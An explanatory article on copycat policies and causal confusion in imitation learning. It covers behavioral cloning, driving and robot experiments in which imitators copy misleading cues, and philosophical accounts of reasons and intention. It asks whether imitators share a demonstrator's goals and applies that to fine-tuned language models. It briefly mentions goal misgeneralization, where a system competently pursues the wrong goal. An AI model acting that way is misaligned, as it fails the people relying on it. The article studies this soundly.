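# What copycat policies imply about whether imitators acquire the demonstrator's goals

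## Imitation learning and the copycat policy

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system, the imitator, to match the recorded choices of a demonstrator, which can be a person or another system. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the imitator observes to what it does. The approach suits tasks in which good behavior is easier to show than to specify, such as gripping a wet cup with the right force.

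Its simplest form is behavioral cloning, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace back to 1964. Cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The recordings supply pairs, each with an observation and the action that the demonstrator took on it, and training adjusts the policy until it predicts the action from the observation. A survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), *Physical AI*, gives the quantity that training minimizes, its loss, as

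$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is the history of observations so far, $g$ is the task, and $a$ is the action the demonstrator took. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ is the probability it gives to that action. A policy that gives probability 1 to every recorded action has a loss of zero. If it gives a recorded action a probability of only 0.01, that action contributes about 4.6 to the loss before averaging. The formula has no term for the demonstrator's reasons for acting or for the results of the action.

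Modern large-scale robot control still relies mainly on behavioral cloning and imitation learning, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026).

### Matching a recording and acting alone

Engineers usually test a cloned policy on held-out recordings, which they set aside before training. A low error on these recordings shows that the policy has not merely memorized its training data, but not that it can drive a car. The demonstrator's actions led to every observation in a recording, so a wrong prediction has no effect on the next frame. On the road, the imitator's actions move the car and therefore affect the next camera image.

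Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. It often has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner that produces different-looking images. An imitator causes it through its own actions. Suppose a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the right. Careful drivers seldom drive close to the kerb, so the recordings contain few images from there, and the policy's next output is less reliable. That output may steer the car even closer to the kerb.

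*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator meets can, in the worst case, make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts for itself. With an error rate of 1 in 100 and a run of 100 steps, the policy could make a mistake at every step. Many cloned policies do far better than this. But *LaWanle* (2026) notes in its review of the field that researchers on automated driving consider it well documented that results on recorded driving differ from results when the policy drives. One common score on recorded driving rewards a model for extrapolating the car's present motion.

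### The traffic light

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example of a policy that matches a demonstrator's actions without learning the reasons for them. A car waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. The policy chooses between two actions, brake and throttle. A single camera image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving, so the designers give the policy several recent frames. Two successive frames also show what the car itself was just doing, so a network can infer the demonstrator's previous action even if it is not an explicit input.

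Suppose a recording calls for 100 predictions of a driver's next action. The driver is already braking and keeps braking for the first 60. At the 61st, the light is green and the driver switches to the throttle, then stays on it for the remaining 39. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99 times in 100. Its only error is at the switch. At the 62nd prediction, the previous action comes from the recording, where the driver has already switched to the throttle, so copying is right again.

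When the policy drives on the road, no demonstrator supplies that throttle. Its last action was to brake, so it brakes again, and it keeps braking after the light turns green. The car never starts, and the policy now errs on 40 of the same 100 steps. The recording contained only one moment with a green light and a foot on the brake. By failing to move, the imitator causes a distribution shift that keeps it in this rare situation.

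A copycat policy is an imitator of this kind, one that predicts the demonstrator's next action mainly from the previous one. It need not repeat the same action forever. If it samples from its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely action, it would switch to the throttle in about 1 of every 61 braking steps, as often as the recording does. The car would eventually pull away, but at a moment unrelated to the color of the light.

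It may seem odd that training should settle on such a rule when the light is in plain view. The same group supplied a reason a year later: Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, compare the copycat's error with that of the policy that would actually perform best. The copycat fails only at changepoints, the moments at which the demonstrator does something new. If each such failure counts as an error of 1, the copycat's average error equals the fraction of changepoints, $\epsilon_{CP}$. Training will therefore prefer the copycat whenever

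$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

where the left side is the average squared error, on the demonstrations, of the best-performing policy. In the example $\epsilon_{CP}$ is 0.01. Suppose a rival policy does read the traffic light but misreads it in three frames, because the lamp is small and the sun is low. It scores 97 against the copycat's 99. It also gets the car across the junction. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy might both drive better and fit the data better than the copycat. It does explain why the problem should worsen as the demonstrator's actions become steadier and the scene harder to read.

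Engineers working on automated driving had seen this pattern before it had this name. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call it the inertia problem. A stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped, so the policy learns to link low speed with no acceleration. A policy can also make the opposite error. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), of the self-driving car company Waymo, warned that a network which receives its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because in the recordings the human driver has always begun to brake. When such a network drives on its own, it never stops at the sign. A copycat policy can therefore be too timid or too bold, depending on what the car was doing a moment ago.

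### The dashboard light

The previous action is only one of the cues that can accompany a demonstrator's choices. De Haan and colleagues introduce the general problem with two imagined driving policies that share an architecture. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models fit the recordings well. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, but model A has learned to brake only when the lamp is on. Since the lamp stays dark until someone brakes, nothing prompts model A to start braking. Model A drives worse despite having more information, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom of the problem.

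The example includes two kinds of observed feature. A cause here is a feature that influences what the demonstrator does, such as the pedestrian. A nuisance variable is a feature that correlates with the demonstrator's action without influencing it, such as the lamp. A moment ago the pedestrian stepped out and the driver braked, which lit the lamp. The driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still in the road. The lamp and the present action both result from these recent events, so they almost always occur together in the recordings.

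Recordings alone therefore make the lamp look like a good reason to brake. An intervention removes the illusion. To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand, whatever would normally determine it, and to see what changes; the notation, from the study of causality, is $do(X)$. Some invented figures show the difference. Say the driver brakes in 20 of every 100 moments, and in 95 of every 100 moments when the lamp is on. Then

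$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{lamp on}) = 0.95, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{lamp on})) = 0.20$$

The first number comes from observing the driver. The second comes from using a switch to turn the lamp on at random moments, which doesn't make the driver brake more than usual. Model A, given the same test, brakes every time the lamp lights up. The imitator closely matches the driver in the recordings but not when the switch controls the lamp.

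Causal confusion, which De Haan and colleagues also call causal misidentification, is this reliance on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's choices but does not cause them. They argue that only a policy that relies on the true causes can withstand any shift in the observations, because a shift changes how the nuisance variables relate to the demonstrator's action but not how the causes influence it. The copycat policy is the special case in which the nuisance variable is the previous action. Some researchers treat "causal confusion" and "copycat behavior" as synonyms, while *Workspace Models* (2026) reserves the first for prediction from incorrect cues and the second for plain copying of past actions.

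Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. They point out that in the experiments behind it the policy can observe all the relevant variables, so nothing is confounded in the strict sense. Given unlimited recordings covering every combination of circumstances, and a model able to express the demonstrator's rule, cloning would find that rule. They attribute the problem to limited data or an inadequate model, made worse because the imitator's actions affect its later inputs. This is a serious objection to the name, and it bears on which remedies one should expect to work. It matters less to whether imitators acquire the demonstrator's goals, because Spencer and colleagues also hold that the learner comes to rely on features that predict the demonstrator's decisions well but then shift when the policy is used. Guo, Dong and colleagues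 (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call the problem a standing hazard of imitation learning under either name.

### The question about goals

The driver at the traffic light braked because the light was red, and presumably wanted to get somewhere without a collision. The copycat policy matched 99 of that driver's 100 choices without using the color of the light. If a policy can match a demonstrator this closely without acting for the same reason, can we infer from a match that it has the same goals?

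The example does not settle whether imitators acquire the demonstrator's goals. A policy that responds correctly to the light would also match the driver, and slightly better, so a high score alone does not show that a policy acts for the driver's reason. The example also leaves open whether a policy that acts for the driver's reason would share the driver's goal. A stalled car is a fairly mild failure, unlike goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

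The question applies beyond cars because developers train many AI systems on human choices. Supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in building a language model, trains the model to reproduce example answers to given prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this step as closely related to behavioral cloning. Developers also use cloning to train language models that operate websites. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) observes that cloning trains such an agent on the situations its teacher reached, but in use the agent must continue from its own earlier outputs, and errors compound. People who want to rely on these systems to share their demonstrators' goals, and not only to reproduce their recorded behavior, need evidence beyond the fact that the behavior matches.

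Centaur offers a test case from psychology. Researchers fine-tuned this language model on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological tasks, and it predicted those choices better than specialized models built for single tasks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, nonetheless argues that it leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both sides. It compared how people and models work through a task, for instance whether they stay with an option after a win. On three tasks, Centaur's average distance from the human pattern was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for three general-purpose models from 2025. Training on choices had therefore made Centaur's way of working more like that of people,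 by more than a strict copycat account would suggest. But these measures still describe patterns in behavior, though in finer detail than the choices do, and a model could match them too without having the participants' reasons.

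## Experiments in which imitators copied the wrong cue

The comparison of Centaur with people does not show which features of a task the model responds to. In games, simulated robots and driving, researchers can add, remove or falsify a feature and observe what the imitator does. These experiments still measure behavior, not goals, but researchers can use them to distinguish between imitators that match recordings of the demonstrator equally well.

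De Haan and colleagues cite three driving projects, the oldest an off-road robot from the mid-2000s, in which imitators given information about their recent past drove worse than imitators without it. None of the three teams described this in causal terms.

### A cue added by hand

To test the causal explanation, de Haan and colleagues took five tasks that cloning can handle and added one piece of information to each. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained on each task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

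The researchers then cloned each demonstrator twice. In the version they call confounded, the imitator's input included the demonstrator's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the list of inputs, at a position not given to the learner. For the Atari games, it was a small white digit in the lower left corner of the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game images had no digit. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations.

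All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out recordings, but they performed differently once they controlled the car, the robot or the game. The original policies approached the demonstrator's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. On Pong, the confounded policy had the lower loss on held-out recordings but scored fewer points, so choosing between the two by that loss would have selected the worse player.

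The two versions differ only in the added cue, so the experiment supports the conclusion that the cue made the imitator worse. It is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because the last move isn't normally shown on the screen. De Haan and colleagues meant the digit to stand in for inputs that reveal past actions less directly, such as a memory. The original Atari policies did well even though they received two successive frames, from which a network could perhaps partly infer the previous move. How easily a network can read the cue may therefore matter as much as whether the cue is there.

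Another measurement in the same paper shows why recordings alone do not reveal which inputs the demonstrator used. For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues estimated how much information each input gives about the demonstrator's action, in bits (one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers). The two true causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action, which had no influence on the demonstrator, gave 0.654, more than one of the causes. A standard remedy is to measure what each input adds once the preceding state and action are known. This fails in MountainCar because the preceding state and action already determine the present state. The three figures drop to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the test would identify none of the inputs as a cause.

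### Cues already present in driving data

For evidence from a more realistic setting, de Haan and colleagues used results that another group had published without this question in mind. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained imitators to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The demonstrator was the game's navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. The imitators saw the view through the windshield and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians, and chose among nine actions, such as going left slowly. In some versions, the plan also showed where the car had just been.

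Wang and colleagues tested each policy at eight places that were not in the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's system took over briefly, and they counted this as an intervention. They tried the plan in two orientations, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce the results for the first orientation.

| Overhead plan | Past positions shown | Loss on held-out recordings | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
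|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel up | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Both papers call the loss "perplexity", but it is the cross-entropy, the same quantity as the cloning loss given earlier. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.989 means the policy typically gave the demonstrator's action a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.834 means about 43%. Seeing its past positions made the imitator better at predicting the demonstrator but cut the distance it could drive unaided (presumably in meters) by nearly half, or by more than half with north up. The collision counts vary too much between runs to be strong evidence on their own.

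Wang and colleagues also tried adding a road map to the plan. This too reduced the distance, to 218.94 and 213.79, but it did not improve the fit to the recordings. Extra input can harm an imitator simply by giving it more to get wrong. Adding the history was unusual because it made the driving worse even though it improved the fit.

That the policy was extrapolating from its own track is an inference, because nobody altered the track during a drive to see whether the policy's actions followed it. Wang and colleagues instead blamed cloning's tendency to overfit the demonstrator's data. The two explanations overlap a good deal, but only the first identifies a specific cue.

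Codevilla and colleagues investigated one particular cue, the car's speed. Their inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, arose in the CARLA simulator, where the demonstrator was a program with full information about the surrounding traffic. The imitator received a single camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn right at the next junction". It could not infer its previous action from a change between frames because it had only one image, but a speed of zero gave it nearly the same information.

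An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 hours of driving to 100. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image raised the success rate considerably, though some cars still failed to start.

The designers supplied the speed because a driver needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Unlike the digit planted in Pong, it was useful as well as misleading, so deleting it would have removed information the network could use. This more realistic setup makes the diagnosis less certain, because a car that stands still when the network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian also counts as an inertia failure.

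In a side result, Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies with the same architecture, settings and recordings, which differed only in the random numbers used during training. One often ran into other vehicles. The other crashed less but tended to stop when there was no danger, and more often ran out of time. The demonstrator had neither habit. The recordings evidently did not determine how an imitator should drive in dense traffic, so the habits each policy learned depended on chance.

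### How predictable an imitator's actions are

In the 2020 paper that introduced the traffic light example, Wen and colleagues tested whether the imitator copied its own previous actions. They used six simulated robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Reacher, Walker2D, Hopper, Humanoid and Ant. The imitator received the robot's joint positions at two successive moments. It needed both because it did not receive the joints' velocities, but the change in position between them also revealed the previous action.

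In the test, the demonstrator and the imitator each control the robot for a while. A small separate network then learns to predict each action from only the nine actions before it. If the imitator relies mainly on its own recent actions, the network should predict the imitator's actions more accurately than the demonstrator's. It did so on all six tasks. The table gives the network's mean squared error on five of them, along with the rewards the demonstrator and imitator earned.

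| Task | Error on demonstrator | Error on imitator | Ratio | Demonstrator's reward | Imitator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 1,336 | 820 |
| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | −10 | −64 |
| Walker2D | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 2,428 | 592 |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.00107 | 8.0 | 1,780 | 293 |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 4,963 | 565 |

Wen and colleagues compared the logarithm of this ratio with the imitator's reward as a share of the demonstrator's, and found that the share falls as the ratio rises. The table shows the same trend. HalfCheetah, with the lowest ratio, kept 61% of the demonstrator's reward, Walker2D 24%, Hopper 16% and Humanoid 11%. (Reacher's rewards are negative, so a share means little there.)

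This is a correlation across a handful of tasks, and it has other possible explanations. Humanoid has a far more complicated body than the rest and may be harder to imitate for that reason. Predictability can also result from failure, because a robot that has fallen over or never started moving is likely to repeat itself whatever went wrong first. Wen and colleagues saw HalfCheetah imitators that never started to move. The squared error also shrinks if the imitator makes smaller movements than the demonstrator. The Walker2D imitator is stronger evidence because it repeated itself before it failed. Its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and then the robot fell.

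The best support comes from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained the imitator to discard information about the previous action that it did not need to predict the next one. Its actions became less predictable and its reward rose on all six tasks. As with Pong, the policy that did the task better had a higher error on held-out recordings. On Walker2D, the error rose from 0.0136 to 0.0229 while the reward more than doubled, to 1,296.

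The Hopper imitator's internal features held much more precise information about the demonstrator's previous action than the next action alone would give. A small network given only the next action could work out the previous one with an error of 0.005. When the network was also given the imitator's features, the error fell to 0.00038, about a thirteenth as large. This test comes closer than any score to showing what a policy relies on, although a network can hold information without acting on it.

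On five of the six tasks in the same experiments, imitators that saw two moments earned more reward than those that saw one, so seeing the past does not always make imitators worse. On HalfCheetah, the reward rose from −38 to 820. It fell only on Humanoid, from 587 to 565, which is well within the variation between training runs. A policy can rely too heavily on its previous action and still outperform one that sees too little to act sensibly, so some copycats will not show the symptom that de Haan and colleagues called telltale, a worse result from more information.

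### Blank cameras and false speeds

By 2023, developers were building planners that take images from several cameras and output the path the car should follow. They often scored these planners open-loop, meaning on recorded drives, where the car doesn't follow the planned path. A common measure was the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of this score depends on the cameras.

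Li and colleagues built a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives no images. Its inputs are the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, together with a driving command such as "turn left". Its paths were 0.35 meters from the human driver's on average. Two leading camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, had average errors of 0.37 and 0.46 meters when given data on the car's own motion, and 1.25 and 1.03 meters without it. Going straight at the present speed gave an error of 0.83 meters, better than either planner working from cameras alone. This is partly because 73.9% of the recordings, which come from a public collection called nuScenes, show a car driving straight ahead.

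Li and colleagues then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect objects, yet its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the distance rose to 3.19 meters. When they set the speed reading to zero, the planner predicted that the car would hardly move, and the distance was 6.16 meters. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports the same dependence on speed readings in a smaller version of VAD, whose planning error rose sharply when the reading was missing or heavily distorted.

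The planner's response to a false speed is the weaker part of this evidence. A car's position in three seconds does depend on its speed, so a good planner should use it, and training never prepared the planner for a moving scene with a reported speed of zero. Its response to blank images is stronger evidence, because it chose almost the same path without them, which no human driver would do if they couldn't see the road.

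Even so, the cameras helped in ways that can't be seen in the average distance. Without them, VAD's planned paths hit another object in 0.54% of cases rather than 0.33%, and ran into the kerb in 3.71% rather than 2.47%. Ego-MLP hit the kerb in 2.93% of cases, against 1.59% for UniAD. A planner can match the human driver in most of the recordings without seeing the road, and the differences appear mainly in the minority where the driver had to react to it.

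### New destinations from the same start

All of Li and colleagues' measurements are open-loop, so they cannot show how such a planner would drive. A recording also contains only one destination, which a planner that extends the car's present motion will often reach by accident. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) addressed both limitations with a closed-loop test, in which the planner's output moves a simulated car and so affects what the car encounters next.

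The experiment used the first second of driving from 3,888 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. A search of the map then found other places, equally far away, that the car could reach by changing lanes, turning or going straight. This produced about 9,096 tests in which the same opening second can lead to different destinations. The planner was MTR, a model trained on about 487,000 scenes to predict where vehicles go next. A run was complete when the car came within two meters of its destination.

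MTR completed 51% of runs on the recorded destinations and 21% on the larger set. It proposes six possible paths from the traffic, the map and the car's past, and in this test it followed the most probable one without being told the destination. If the larger set includes the recorded destinations, as the description implies, the number of completed runs barely changed, from about 1,980 to about 1,870, which is roughly what a planner would score if it drove the same way regardless of its assigned destination.

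Zhou and colleagues call the first comparison unfair, so they also ran a version that always follows whichever of the six paths ends nearest the destination. It completed 31% of runs. In another 45% the car got stuck, neither arriving nor crashing nor leaving the road. This result is more informative, because MTR had help choosing a path and still often had no suitable one. The 31% can't be cleanly compared with the 51%, because MTR reached the 51% without that help and the new destinations are harder to reach. A version with added reinforcement learning completed 50% of runs, but it hit something in 22% and left the road in 27%.

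Of these experiments, the one by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to testing goals, but its "goal" is a point the researchers chose on a map. The experiment tests whether a planner trained on other people's journeys can plan for a new destination. It does not test what the human drivers wanted, or whether the planner wants anything.

### The finding in 2025 and 2026

Researchers on automated driving still treat the problem as open. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), planners trained by imitation do well open-loop but often do much worse closed-loop. The paper's improved planner outperformed its rivals but completed only 48.64% of the routes in a demanding simulator. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to a design that feeds the car's own motion straight into the planning module, where it can bypass the camera images.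 *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) lists such shortcuts among the field's unsolved problems.

A policy that loses one misleading cue can switch to another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a policy for fast drone flight copied the last velocity command it had sent. When the designers withheld that command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead, which carries much the same information. So do the two video frames in the traffic light example and the speed reading in Codevilla and colleagues' cars. Removing one misleading input therefore does not prove that a policy has started to act for the demonstrator's reasons.

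A robot experiment by Guo and colleagues repeats the design of the Pong test with current equipment. They attach a small module to a large robot model, and the module learns corrections from a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. Its training target is

$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$$

where $a_h$ is the operator's action and $a_b$ is the action the robot model intended. In a simulated task, laying a soft pad on a target area, the robot model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. With the module it succeeded in 95%. When the module also received $a_b$ as an input, success fell to 40%, below the robot model on its own. In many of the failures the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out.

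Guo and colleagues explain that a module which sees the robot model's action, $a_b$, can copy it with the sign reversed. The two outputs then sum to an action that no longer contains $a_b$, so the module has to learn to produce the operator's whole action from a few takeovers. They class this as causal confusion, but the label fits only loosely, because the module still has to work out the operator's action from the camera images. It may fail more because it has too much to learn than because it ignores the operator's reasons. The result confirms that one extra input can turn a large gain into a loss. Guo and colleagues add that each known case of causal confusion has so far needed its own remedy, apart from the general but laborious one of going back to the demonstrator with questions.

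Some recent robot policies have the opposite fault of depending too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that this is often true of diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Training these policies to predict their past actions along with their future ones, nearly the reverse of what helped Wen and colleagues' imitators, tripled performance across ten simulated and real tasks. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) could not always reproduce the benefit, and attributed part of it to a separate choice to keep the image-processing part of the network fixed.

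An imitator can thus go wrong by copying the previous action, and the likelihood of this depends on the model, the inputs and the task. *BPP* (2026), which studies robots that need to remember earlier events, describes misleading correlations as the conventional explanation for trouble with history and tests whether it still holds for policies that output several actions at once. Ignoring past actions is the opposite fault, and it also gives little support to the idea that imitators pick up the demonstrator's reasons. If a demonstrator opens the left drawer because the right one was empty, an imitator that ignores what it has already done misses that reason just as much as one that repeats its last movement.

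## What it means to share a demonstrator's reasons and goals

A demonstrator opens the left drawer because the right one was empty, and is presumably looking for something, such as scissors. An imitator could open the left drawer too, but not because the right one was empty. It could also open the left drawer for that reason without looking for scissors. "It learned to do what the demonstrator does" can mean that the imitator shares the demonstrator's choice, reason or goal, so each needs its own definition.

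### Choices, causes and goals

Let $X$ stand for everything the imitator observes and $A$ for the action, with subscripts $D$ for the demonstrator and $I$ for the imitator. The imitator shares the demonstrator's choices if

$$P_I(A \mid X = x) = P_D(A \mid X = x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the recordings}$$

In practice engineers settle for a close match. A low error on held-out recordings is direct evidence for this condition only.

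The imitator shares the causes of those choices if

$$P_I(A \mid do(X = x)) = P_D(A \mid do(X = x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here, as with the lamp on a switch, someone sets the observed features by hand. If $X$ includes everything the demonstrator reacts to, the two conditions agree on the situations the recordings cover, which is why Spencer and colleagues could object that nothing was confounded in the strict sense. The interventional condition adds cases missing from the recordings, such as a lit brake lamp on an empty road with nobody braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an imitator can get all such cases right only if it has learned which features influence the demonstrator.

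Sharing a goal is a matter of outcomes. In an idealized case, the demonstrator ranks outcomes by a score $U$, called a utility function, and always takes the action with the best expected score. The imitator shares the goal if it does the same with the same $U$:

$$A_I(x) \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_I} \mathbb{E}_I\left[U \mid do(a), x\right]$$

$\mathcal{A}_I$ is the set of actions open to the imitator, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the expectation according to its own beliefs. Both can differ from the demonstrator's, so two drivers with the same goal may act differently. A driver whose car has better brakes can brake later, and one whose car has a heat sensor can respond to a pedestrian's warmth, which the demonstrator never perceived. No real driver maximizes anything this exactly, and for most purposes it is enough to use a looser version in which the imitator pursues the same outcome as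 the demonstrator and changes its means when circumstances change.

### Five drivers

Suppose the demonstrator brakes for pedestrians and wants nobody hurt. In the recordings, the pedestrians are always upright and the brakes always work. Five imagined drivers behave exactly, or almost exactly, as the demonstrator does in these recordings. The lamp driver brakes when the dashboard lamp is on. The repeater does whatever it did a moment ago. The shape driver stops for any upright shape ahead. The protector wants nobody hurt, and would swerve or sound the horn if that worked better than braking. The matcher wants only to do whatever the demonstrator would do in its place. We are assuming that the last two want something, which nobody could infer from the recordings.

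The table shows how they behave in five tests that aren't in the recordings. The car is moving with the throttle on, and the matcher has learned the demonstrator's habits perfectly.

| Test | Lamp driver | Repeater | Shape driver | Protector | Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches the lamp on; the road is empty | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| A pedestrian steps out; the lamp is dark | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
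| A person has fallen in the road | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes |
| A pedestrian is ahead; the brakes are dead | Drives on | Drives on | Presses the dead pedal | Swerves, sounds the horn | Swerves, sounds the horn |
| A pedestrian is ahead in fog; the demonstrator would not notice | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes | Drives on |

The lamp driver and the repeater share the demonstrator's choices but not their causes. The shape driver is a harder case because its cue influences the demonstrator, who recognizes pedestrians partly by their shape. Whether it shares the causes depends on how finely $X$ divides the scene. It does if $X$ records only whether something upright is ahead, but not if $X$ distinguishes people from bollards, or standing people from people lying down. Any claim that an imitator has learned the right causes is therefore relative to a list of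 features, and de Haan and colleagues assume that the features are already separated.

The case of the dead brakes shows the difference between causes and goals. If we corrected the shape driver until it braked for people in any posture and for nothing else, it would respond to the right feature in every scene with working brakes, but it would still press the pedal when the brakes were dead. One could correctly object that this shows only that the list of interventions was too short, since the state of the brakes is another feature to set by hand. An imitator that meets the condition for every setting of every feature will swerve when the demonstrator would.

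The matcher also meets the interventional condition, but in the fog it runs over a pedestrian. It sees the pedestrian and drives on anyway, because the demonstrator would have failed to see the pedestrian and driven on. The protector brakes, which the demonstrator would not have done. The matcher is therefore the better imitator under the interventional condition, even though the protector is the better driver by the demonstrator's own standards.

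Training a policy to match a demonstrator does not necessarily give it the goal of matching. The lamp driver has a low cloning loss, meaning it matches the demonstrator closely, but it has no goal of matching anyone. On an unfamiliar road, it would respond to the lamp without trying to work out what the demonstrator would do.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have long faced the same difficulty with people. The standard starting point is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which Speaks explains step by step in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (2004). For Davidson, a reason consists of a pro-attitude, roughly a desire, toward actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. But someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that being why they did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's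 *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a person who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. The person might act on only one of them. Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that caused the action, and that rival accounts leave "because" unexplained.

This carries over to imitators. A driving policy may register the pedestrian somewhere in its network while the lamp determines whether it brakes.

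Davidson saw that a desire and a matching belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and Speaks notes that the hard part is saying what the right way is. One proposal is that the agent must keep guiding the action toward its end. A learner driver whose leg stiffens in panic at the sight of a child, and happens to press the brake, isn't guiding the action, because the leg would have pressed any pedal under it. The requirement that an imitator change its means when circumstances change is meant to exclude such cases.

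According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers no longer share Davidson's view that a person's reasons are mental states. They take a reason to be the consideration in light of which the person acts, such as the fact that somebody is in the road. The entry also distinguishes reasons in this sense from goals. The driver's reason for braking is that somebody is in the road, and the goal is that nobody gets hurt. The entry further distinguishes considerations that merely explain an action from those that favor it or guide the agent. The demonstrator's pedestrian does all three, whereas the lamp explains why the lamp driver brakes but doesn't favor braking.

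### A test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define acting for a reason in a way that can be calculated. They say an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had the outcome been guaranteed under that action too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since Bob would still want the fire even if the car were certain to burn without it.

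In simplified form, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends outcome $O$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{O_\pi}\right]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative policy, with $O$ held at the value it has under $\pi$. The full definition also covers cases where several outcomes justify an action only when taken together. It uses the smallest set of outcomes that suffices, which excludes by-products.

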